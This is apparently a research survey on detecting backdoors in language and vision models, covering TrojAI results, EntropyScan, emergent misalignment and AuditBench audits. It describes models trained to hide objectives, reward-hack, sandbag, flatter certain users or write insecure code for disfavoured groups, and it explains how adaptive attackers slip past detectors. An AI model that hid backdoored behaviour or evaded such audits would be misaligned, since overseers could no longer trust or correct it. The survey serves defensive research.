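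| SPY Lab 3 | Fixed string at the end of the prompt | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab 5 | Fixed string at the end of the prompt | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Every trigger stood out, but a buyer wouldn't know the triggers. The near-miss prompts are a better guide to what an inspector might see, and in two of the eight models they scored below the top 5%. Ordinary prompt groups gave useful clues in some cases. In the Harry Potter model, general questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. An inspector who saw both near the top of the list could make a reasonable guess at the trigger.

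Fixed-string triggers are harder to identify because an arbitrary string has no related subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find them from ordinary prompts alone. The two SPY Lab models may also have had high near-miss scores because their anchor had been through different safety training, which made some disagreement about harmful requests likely even without a backdoor.

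The full test covered 12 suspect models, all with seven to nine billion parameters. Besides the eight in the table, it included models that deliberately underperformed on tests, exploited flaws in automated grading or avoided politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek was one of two Chinese models tested for political censorship, and none of the relevant groups appeared in its top ten.

The method's main limit is that it ranks groups of prompts without determining whether the model has a backdoor. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or backdoored, so somebody has to decide whether they indicate a backdoor. The researchers also report no detection rate or false positive rate for whole models. They included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. A fully independent collection would be a harder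 test.

They also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. This made the Harry Potter backdoor less reliable, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide it without weakening it. But in one version, the general Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts. An inspector who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works about half the time can still do serious harm.

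### EntropyScan for models that read images

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Such a model divides a picture into patches, and its attention determines how much it draws on each patch as it writes. Ge and colleagues found that a backdoor changes how attention is distributed across the patches even when the picture doesn't contain the trigger. The change is clearest in the first layer of the language model.

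EntropyScan measures how evenly the attention is spread. If p_j is the share that goes to patch j, the measure is

H = 1 − Σ p_j²

H is 0.99 when attention is spread equally over 100 patches, and about 0.75 when one patch takes half and the other 99 share the rest equally. EntropyScan calculates H for 200 clean pictures in both the official version of the model and the suspect. It then measures how far each result is from the official version's norm, and summarises the difference between the two models as an AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means that the suspect's results look no more unusual than the official version's. EntropyScan flags the suspect if the AUC is 0.8 or above.

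Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, built from two vision-language models with three types of attack. It detected 97.3% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones, taking about four seconds per model. They had fine-tuned the clean models with the same settings as the backdoored ones, so EntropyScan wasn't just detecting fine-tuning. But 96 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 3%. Legitimate training on very different pictures, such as medical scans, might shift attention more than the clean training in this test did.

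The detector mainly needs the official clean model, which must have the same architecture as the suspect model. It was also weaker against ShadowCast, an attack that makes imperceptible changes across a whole picture. Its average AUC was 1.000 when at least 4.28% of the training examples were poisoned, but fell to 0.766, below the threshold for flagging a model, when only 0.14% were. At that level, the backdoors had an attack success rate of only 16.2%. At 0.57%, the backdoor worked almost half the time and the AUC was 0.836, barely high enough to flag the model.

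An attacker who knew about EntropyScan could get close to the threshold with a much stronger backdoor. Ge and colleagues trained ShadowCast models to keep their attention near normal, and the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813 under the heaviest penalty they tried. The attack success rate also fell, from 80.9% to 70.3%, which they regard as a sign that EntropyScan is resilient. But the attacker had still kept most of the backdoor's effect and was close to avoiding detection.

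## What the detection competitions measured

Researchers often test a backdoor detector on models they backdoored themselves, so the test may unintentionally favour the detector. In a competition, the organisers plant the backdoors and other people look for them. The largest was TrojAI, a US programme whose final report came out in January 2026. Academic conferences have held smaller contests, most of which asked entrants to find triggers in a model they knew was backdoored.

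### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and paid four groups to build detectors. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International each led one group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with three other laboratories. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the goal is software that can check a finished model quickly and accurately before anyone deploys it. Outside researchers could also enter, although fewer did than the organisers had hoped.

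The testers trained 19,264 models during the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. They divided the models into rounds, each with its own task, such as recognising road signs or answering questions about a text. In most rounds, they published a training set of models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and kept a test set and a holdout set secret.

Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on models the team never saw (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). The program ran without a network connection and estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. NIST then posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours.

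This arrangement stopped people from studying the hidden models by hand, so the scores measure what software can do alone. It also limited how long detectors could run. In one round on object detection (finding and labelling the objects in a picture), a detector had ten minutes per model. Older methods such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours, because they had to consider every object and every possible wrong label.

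Before it switched to ROC-AUC, TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy:

CE = −(1/N) · Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of models, p is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. To beat an early round, a team had to halve that score to about 0.345.

A detector could score badly on cross-entropy and still be useful. In August 2020, one team's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times that of guessing, but its ROC-AUC was 0.71.

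### Scores from images to language models

The table gives results from eleven rounds. Except in the last row, the score is the best that Reese and colleagues list for the teams that worked on trigger inversion and related methods. Other teams sometimes did better.

| Round | Task | Labelled models released | Hidden test models | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
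| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Navigating a simple game | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | 120 | 0.99 |
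| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Instruction-following language models | 11 | 136 | Below 0.60 for all submissions |

Scores above 0.9 were common, even after TrojAI sharply cut the number of labelled models to push teams towards methods that would work with little data. But scores didn't improve steadily, because they could drop when teams faced a new task. Teams struggled in the network-traffic round and again in August 2024 with models that analyse Windows malware, where the five best detectors averaged only 0.72.

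The best score can also overstate how well the field as a whole performs. In the February 2023 object-detection round, the winner scored 0.93 and the next team about 0.76, so a buyer who licensed the second-best detector would have had a much weaker product.

### Perfect scores in April 2024

TrojAI's most impressive result on language models came in the April 2024 round, when detectors from four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. One of these detectors, BAIT, reconstructs a payload from its first word. BAIT also scored 1.0 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without tuning.

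The result is unlikely to be luck. If six of the twelve test models had backdoors, a detector guessing at random would rank all six above the clean models once in 924 attempts, on average. But twelve models are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. A detector that caught 61% of backdoored models in the long run would still catch six out of six about one time in twenty.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. TrojAI included a backdoored model in the round only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate above 95%. The triggers and payloads were fixed phrases, and the models had learned them so thoroughly that they often completed the phrases unprompted. For example, one model always followed the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

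The TrojAI programme mostly tested strong backdoors. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, estimated that some of its test models had attack success rates of 90% to 95%. An attacker may not need a backdoor that reliable. If a backdoor fires 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of setting it off at least once. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples, which would make the poisoning harder to notice.

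### What happened with weaker backdoors

The testers had trained more language models than they used in April 2024, and some of the unused ones had failed the 95% rule. They selected 12 models in which every trigger fell short of 95% and ran the best detector from each leading team on them. The four detectors that had earned perfect scores now gave very different results, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

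Even a backdoor that fired nine times in ten would have counted as "weaker" here. The set was small, so the individual scores are imprecise. Still, a perfect score on strong backdoors didn't guarantee a good score on slightly less reliable ones.

Reese and colleagues don't say why the results varied. For a detector like BAIT, the reason may partly be that its mathematical guarantee depends on the attack success rate. With a ten-token payload and a success rate of 95%, the average probability of the last token is guaranteed to be at least roughly 0.95, above BAIT's threshold of 0.9. With a success rate of 50%, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 0.47. The true probability could still exceed the threshold, but this is no longer guaranteed.

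The testers repeated the experiment on the August 2023 question-answering round and got a much more encouraging result. To enter that round, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered questions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's answers match the ones the attacker wanted. The leftover models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6, so these backdoors really were weak.

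The testers ran every detector that teams had submitted to the round by March 2024. Most lost some accuracy, but the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores were not especially likely to lose more, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to recognise strong backdoors.

These question-answering models were much smaller than the language models of 2024, and the teams had ten times as many labelled examples to learn from. Either difference might explain why the detectors held up better, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector's score on strong backdoors will carry over to weak ones, even if it did for another kind of model.

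### Detectors that fitted one round

A detector can score well by learning quirks of the models it was trained on, but this won't help it detect backdoors in models built by others. TrojAI's testers checked for this in two ways.

Each detector's results on the published models were compared with its results on the hidden ones. In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions from a team that included Purdue University did very well on the published models but badly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so teams don't seem to have used repeated submissions to work out the secret answers.

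The testers also ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds involved image classification, but many detectors worked well only on models from the round they were built for. One of Arm's detectors did well on the December models and poorly on those from August and February. The Purdue team's detectors gradually became more general. Its February versions also did well on the August models and reasonably well on those from December.

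A plan to repeat the comparison with newer image models failed because PyTorch had changed and the old detectors could no longer load them. A scanner therefore needs regular maintenance even if its method remains sound.

In ten of the first eleven rounds, combining the teams' best submissions gave a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. But this improvement didn't always carry over to the holdout models, and a buyer who wanted to combine detectors would have to pay for and run several tools.

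### The effect of training settings

A model's maker chooses how long to train it, how many examples to process at once and how far to adjust the weights at each step. A buyer usually doesn't know these settings, and they often affected whether TrojAI's detectors gave the right answer.

To measure how much each property of a model affected detection, the testers trained a decision tree to imitate each good detector, then calculated how much each property changed the tree's predictions. The network's design and the source of its data usually made little difference, but training settings mattered more. In the August 2022 object-detection round, detectors correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% of those trained for longer.

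The pattern was different in February 2021, when image models that needed fewer training epochs were harder to judge. The testers had not controlled all these properties, so some of the apparent effects may have other causes. They also had very few models for the number of possible configurations, with about 300 representing some 900 million in the February 2021 round.

The type of trigger sometimes mattered even more. In a January 2022 round on language tasks, the better detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, but they correctly classified only 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of all other models. Every model with that trigger was backdoored, so the detectors missed about two-thirds of them.

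The testers found a similar effect when they trained linear probes to recognise triggered prompts in models from the April 2024 round. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's training examples placed the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere after it. The payload's position predicted the probe's success better than the attack success rate did.

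### The verdict on large language models

After April 2024, TrojAI made its language-model backdoors less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the payload was now a change of topic in the answer. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It tailored each advertisement to the question, so a detector could not look for one repeated sentence.

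Every detector submitted to the October 2024 round had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, not far above guessing. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than if they had given every model a probability of 0.5. The testers considered the scores too poor to support further analysis. The less predictable payloads are a plausible cause, but the teams also had only 11 labelled models to work with and 136 to judge.

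The final report calls the security of large language models an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues say that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts, makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also say defences are falling behind as models grow to tens and hundreds of billions of parameters.

TrojAI's results show only that its detectors could find reliable backdoors with fixed phrases in small language models, and that they failed once the organisers changed the task. The programme ran only two detection rounds on large language models, and none of those models had more than nine billion parameters, so its warning about the largest models is a prediction. "Obsolete" is also too strong for backdoors that give a fixed reply, since Microsoft's scanner later found most of them in the company's own tests.

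Reese was more hopeful about how people might use the technology. He told SIGNAL Media he would like to see a commercial "anti-virus" for AI models and an independent laboratory that checks models before the government buys them.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted the Trojan Detection Challenge in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 contest used image classifiers and had separate tracks for attacking models, detecting backdoors and analysing them. The detection track attracted no more than 18 teams, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later contest by the European Space Agency.

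The organisers of the 2022 challenge designed its backdoors to evade detection, which made it a harder test than one with ordinary poisoned models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used the challenge's models, which had started from different random weights, to show how much a linear weight classifier depends on sorting the weights.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models and set a different task. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model from the Pythia family, and each trigger made the model produce a particular text. They told entrants that the model had backdoors, gave them the exact texts, and asked them to work out the triggers.

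The contest scored the proposed triggers in two ways. Recall measured how closely their wording matched that of the real triggers. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measured how often the proposed triggers made the model produce the required text, whether or not they resembled the real ones.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), by an entrant in the contest, puts the top recall at around 0.16. Sampling sentences that merely looked like the example triggers did about as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) gives the figures for several methods:

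| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.14 | Not reported |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sampling scores above zero because short phrases often share a few words by chance. Three of the search methods scored lower than random sampling. GCG, which repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen output more likely, found inputs that produced that output 98.7% of the time, but its recall was only 0.027 above random sampling.

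The gap between the two measures matters to anyone who relies on trigger inversion, because an input that forces a model to write a certain text may be unrelated to a planted trigger. An extensive search can sometimes find inputs that force a clean model to write the same text. The 2023 challenge couldn't test how often this happens, since its task included no clean models. A high REASR is therefore no evidence that a method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

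The entrant also suspected that the organisers had made the backdoors easier to recover than a real attacker would. If so, the low recall is even more discouraging. Model-level detection may still be possible, because a detector can recognise a backdoored model without recovering the exact trigger, as Microsoft's often did.

### The SaTML contests of 2024

SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two relevant contests in 2024. One concerned universal jailbreak backdoors, which make a language model comply with any harmful request when the prompt contains the trigger. An attacker can plant one by corrupting the human ratings that developers use to train a model to be helpful and safe. Entrants knew that the models were backdoored and what the backdoors did, and they searched for the triggers. They could test each candidate trigger by checking whether it stopped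 the model from refusing harmful requests. This test wouldn't reveal a backdoor that did something else.

The other contest tested whether people could understand what a detector had found. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes its two tasks, both using one image classifier with 16 backdoors. The organisers disclosed 12 of the triggers and challenged entrants to produce pictures that help people recognise them. They kept the other four secret and let entrants use any method to find them.

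For the first task, 100 people looked at the entrants' pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would have been right 12.5% of the time. Members of TrojAI's test team came second with FEUD, which reconstructs a possible trigger and uses an image generator to make it look more natural. Across the 12 triggers, people chose correctly about 45% of the time.

That average combines very good results with useless ones. People recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but the texture of elephant skin only 5% and an apple 3%. FEUD was built for small patches, and it did badly when the trigger was a visual style applied to the whole picture. A strong backdoor wasn't necessarily easier to recognise. The elephant-skin trigger worked every time, whereas the fork worked on only 31% of pictures.

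The four secret triggers were ordinary objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Their attack success rates ranged from 18% to 40%. The contest received five entries with guesses at the triggers. Entrants did not have to decide whether the classifier was backdoored, so the contest produced no false positive rate.

### What contestants knew

Contestants nearly always started with information that a buyer lacks. TrojAI teams were closest to a buyer's position because they had to judge unfamiliar models without knowing the trigger or payload in each one. But they knew that about half the models had backdoors, and labelled examples showed them what kind to expect. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and the SaTML image contest, entrants already knew whether the model had a backdoor, which is a buyer's main question.

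| Information | TrojAI teams | Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge | Entrants in the SaTML image contest | A typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned models | About half | The only model was poisoned | The only model was poisoned | Unknown |
| Attack family | Shown by labelled examples | Text triggers that produce set texts | Patches, visual styles and natural objects | Unknown |
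| Clean comparison models | Hundreds in early rounds, a handful by 2024 | Public Pythia models | Public versions of the same classifier | Sometimes the base model, rarely a labelled collection |
| Payload | Type shown by examples, exact payload hidden | Exact text supplied | Wrong labels, disclosed for at least 12 of the 16 backdoors | Unknown |

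## Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI's organisers knew which of their models had backdoors because they had planted them. But a model can also learn trigger-like behaviour from ordinary training. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes how this happens in classifiers. If a strong pattern in clean training data goes with one label, the model may learn the pattern as a shortcut to that label. Adding the pattern to a different input can then produce the label, much as a planted trigger would. An attacker who works out the pattern can exploit it without tampering with the model.

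Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model may treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to fool the model. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" for such weaknesses, because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

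### Comparing errors inside and outside a condition

TrojAI's researchers looked for natural trojans by comparing how often a model makes mistakes when some condition holds and when it doesn't. The condition must be one that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as the month in which a satellite took a picture. Let p be the error rate on the n pictures that meet the condition, p′ the error rate on the n′ pictures that don't, and p* the error rate on all of them together. The score is

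z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

A score near zero means the condition makes little difference. For a condition chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a score above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

The researchers tried this on an image model they had fine-tuned on Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images. The model chose the right category, out of about 60, for 67% of images. They tested four kinds of condition: time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone. For time of day, they tried windows of one to twelve hours with every possible starting hour, and kept the window with the most extreme score.

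For military facilities, that hour was 8:00 to 9:00, with a z-score of −14.3, meaning the model made fewer errors then than in the rest of the day. Someone who wanted to hide a base from this model would therefore prefer the satellite to pass at another time.

The z-score measures how unlikely the difference is to be due to chance, not how large it is. If the model misclassified 13% of 1,000 pictures from that hour and 35% of 10,000 others, the score would be about −14. With ten times as many pictures in each group, error rates of 28% and 35% would give the same score, although the difference would matter much less in practice.

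Trying 288 windows and keeping the most extreme makes a high score more likely, but is unlikely to produce one as high as 14. It is less clear that the time of day is the cause, because the method assumes that the conditions are independent, and here they may not be. The model also made fewer errors on military facilities in map zones 36 to 40 (z = −15.5), which include much of the Middle East. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same local time each day. If the dataset records universal time, most pictures from 8:00 to 9:00 would come from one part of the world, and both scores might mean only that the model recognises bases there more easily. Reese and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

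### Do natural trojans cause false alarms?

A detector that finds a natural trojan in a clean model may report a backdoor. To see how common this might be, TrojAI's researchers counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. When detectors from several teams make the same mistake, the cause is probably in the model rather than in one detector.

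The wrongly flagged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which for these classifiers meant training on deliberately altered inputs. Yet the organisers wanted robust models so that detectors could more easily tell planted backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model with no backdoor. Training data also seemed to matter. In the March 2021 round, in which models judged the sentiment of a text, at least half of the detectors flagged 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of those 36 were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. But neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were not widely flagged.

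The researchers then checked whether clean models had weaknesses that a detector could mistake for a planted trigger. Using road-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, they searched for small patches that would make a model misread a sign. They found some in clean models, but no small patch worked more than 80% of the time unless the search had rediscovered a planted trigger. Planted triggers nearly always worked. The researchers concluded that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores.

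That round was a poor place to look, however, because at least half of the detectors had flagged only one of its 108 clean models. Elsewhere in the report, Reese and colleagues say that natural weaknesses often led to false positives. A direct test would check whether the clean models with the highest vulnerability scores are also the ones detectors flag most often. They left this for future work, so the link is plausible but unproven.

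The report has almost nothing on natural trojans in language models. It has a chapter with that title, but the poisoned models in it, one version of Llama 2 and two of Gemma 2, all had deliberately planted backdoors. The researchers measured the models' attention to the trigger words and hoped that others would try the same analysis on naturally trojaned models.

### Fine-tuning that leaves a trigger behind

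Better evidence on language models comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Developers can suppress this behaviour by mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning or by training on harmless data afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these remedies remove the bad behaviour or only confine it to certain prompts.

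In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions about other subjects. For instance, it answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had extended both the trigger and the payload beyond its examples.

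The table shows this result with others from the same study. The percentages for the fish recipes are for one question, and the rest are averages over eight questions.

| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
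| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

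Adding harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, but didn't remove the behaviour completely. The teaching result was specific to GPT-4.1; GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model worse in general and also ties bad behaviour to features of the examples, such as code templates. Harmless data corrects the general effect but may not remove the link to those features. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports a similar effect across seven experimental set-ups, where what the model learned often became conditional on patterns in the training data.

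The triggers can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues reused data from a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on inductive backdoors, which a model infers from its training data instead of memorising. The data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers.

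Researchers tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that gives the model an innocent reason for the odd behaviour. The instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of ten models then almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, even when asked for the unusual format, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, or after "When roleplaying, be funny!", where the rate ranged from zero to 90% across models. A different inoculation instruction left a much narrower trigger.

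Checking the training data one example at a time might not reveal this problem, because liking Wagner is harmless. A seminar at MIT (2026) included emergent misalignment as one case where individual examples may not show what a dataset will teach a model.

These experiments were small, and the researchers chose the bad data deliberately. In the code experiments, though, the model came to associate bad behaviour with a Python format that the researchers hadn't chosen as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case from Anthropic, where models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training made them behave well in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where they worked as agents.

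### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for conditional behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a large language model in public use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the organisation it was writing code for. They tried 121 versions of this detail, including one with no organisation, and ran each task five times per version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the published weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the answers.

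Without any added detail in the prompt, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

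Each version produced 250 programs. If the baseline came from a single version, 19% and 27.2% correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 120 comparisons. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the code got worse for several groups that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

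Another language model judged whether the programs were secure, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one, but a judge influenced by the word "Tibet" could exaggerate the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Since the researchers used the raw model, this behaviour must come from its weights.

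CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to produce it. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects. That training may also have taught the model negative associations with some groups, which then affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, and the insecure code might then be an accident even if the refusals were intentional. But CrowdStrike had no access to the training data or to DeepSeek's decisions, and a deliberate backdoor could produce the same test results.

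### Blind audits for hidden objectives

CrowdStrike could guess which subjects to test because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task. In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to identify it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier audits by human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores by cheating. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, prompts and answers alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

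Human audits are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take the test again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
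| Human teams, Marks and colleagues | Auditing tools | Three of four teams found the hidden objective |
| Human teams, Taylor and colleagues | Prompts and answers only | Not enough to identify the underperforming models |
| AI agent, Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Correct in 35.5% of attempts |
| AI agent, Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | Correct in 58.0% of attempts |
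| AI agent, Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | Correct in 22.3% of attempts |

Access to the models' internals helped less than might be expected. Steering made the models report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Other internal tools helped with some models. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's activations in words.

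In another behaviour that worked much like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar method to make a model leak its trigger.

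The results also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Across all tools, the agent was right in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was right in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Real cases may be harder still, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour trained in by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the study can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model.

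### Does a backdoor need an attacker?

Researchers disagree about whether the word "backdoor" implies intent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by behaviour that an attacker has specified. It treats a general weakening of a model's safety, which needs no trigger, as a separate problem. Even harmless fine-tuning data can cause this weakening, the paper found. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on a condition but nobody has shown that an attacker chose it. Dubiński and colleagues say only that conditional misalignment "resembles a backdoor".

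Insecure code puts the person who runs it at the same risk whether or not anyone intended the flaw. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) logged CrowdStrike's earlier findings as an AI incident because of the indirect harm that flawed code could cause. It makes sense to define a backdoor by the model's behavior, which testers can observe, and to treat sabotage as a further claim that needs its own evidence.

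Intent matters when a company decides what to do next. If a supplier planted a backdoor, the company has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier. If the behaviour arose by accident, retraining and better tests may be enough. A detector's alarm can't show which happened, because either cause could produce the same trigger and payload. Training records or an unexplained edit to the weights would be better evidence, but they might not be conclusive, since an attacker could add a small amount of bad data to a training set that looks like a mistake.

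Detectors built for planted backdoors may also miss emergent ones. In CrowdStrike's tests, mentioning Tibet multiplied the share of vulnerable programs by about 1.4, but Microsoft's code test requires a doubling. The scanner would probably not flag DeepSeek-R1 even if it had the exact words to try. BAIT requires a nearly fixed payload, so it would work poorly on a conditionally misaligned model, which can misbehave in many ways.

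The activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues suits emergent behaviour better because it doesn't depend on a fixed trigger or payload, although it failed to bring out political censorship in a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks aren't enough. A company could give the assistant its usual tasks with and without details such as the company's name, location and customers, and compare the error rates, much as TrojAI's researchers did with satellite images. This would reveal only the conditions somebody thought to test, but it would work whether or not anyone had planted them.

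## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can catch them all, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. Their proofs concern backdoors that an expert designs to be undetectable, so they do not show how well scanners can detect more ordinary ones.

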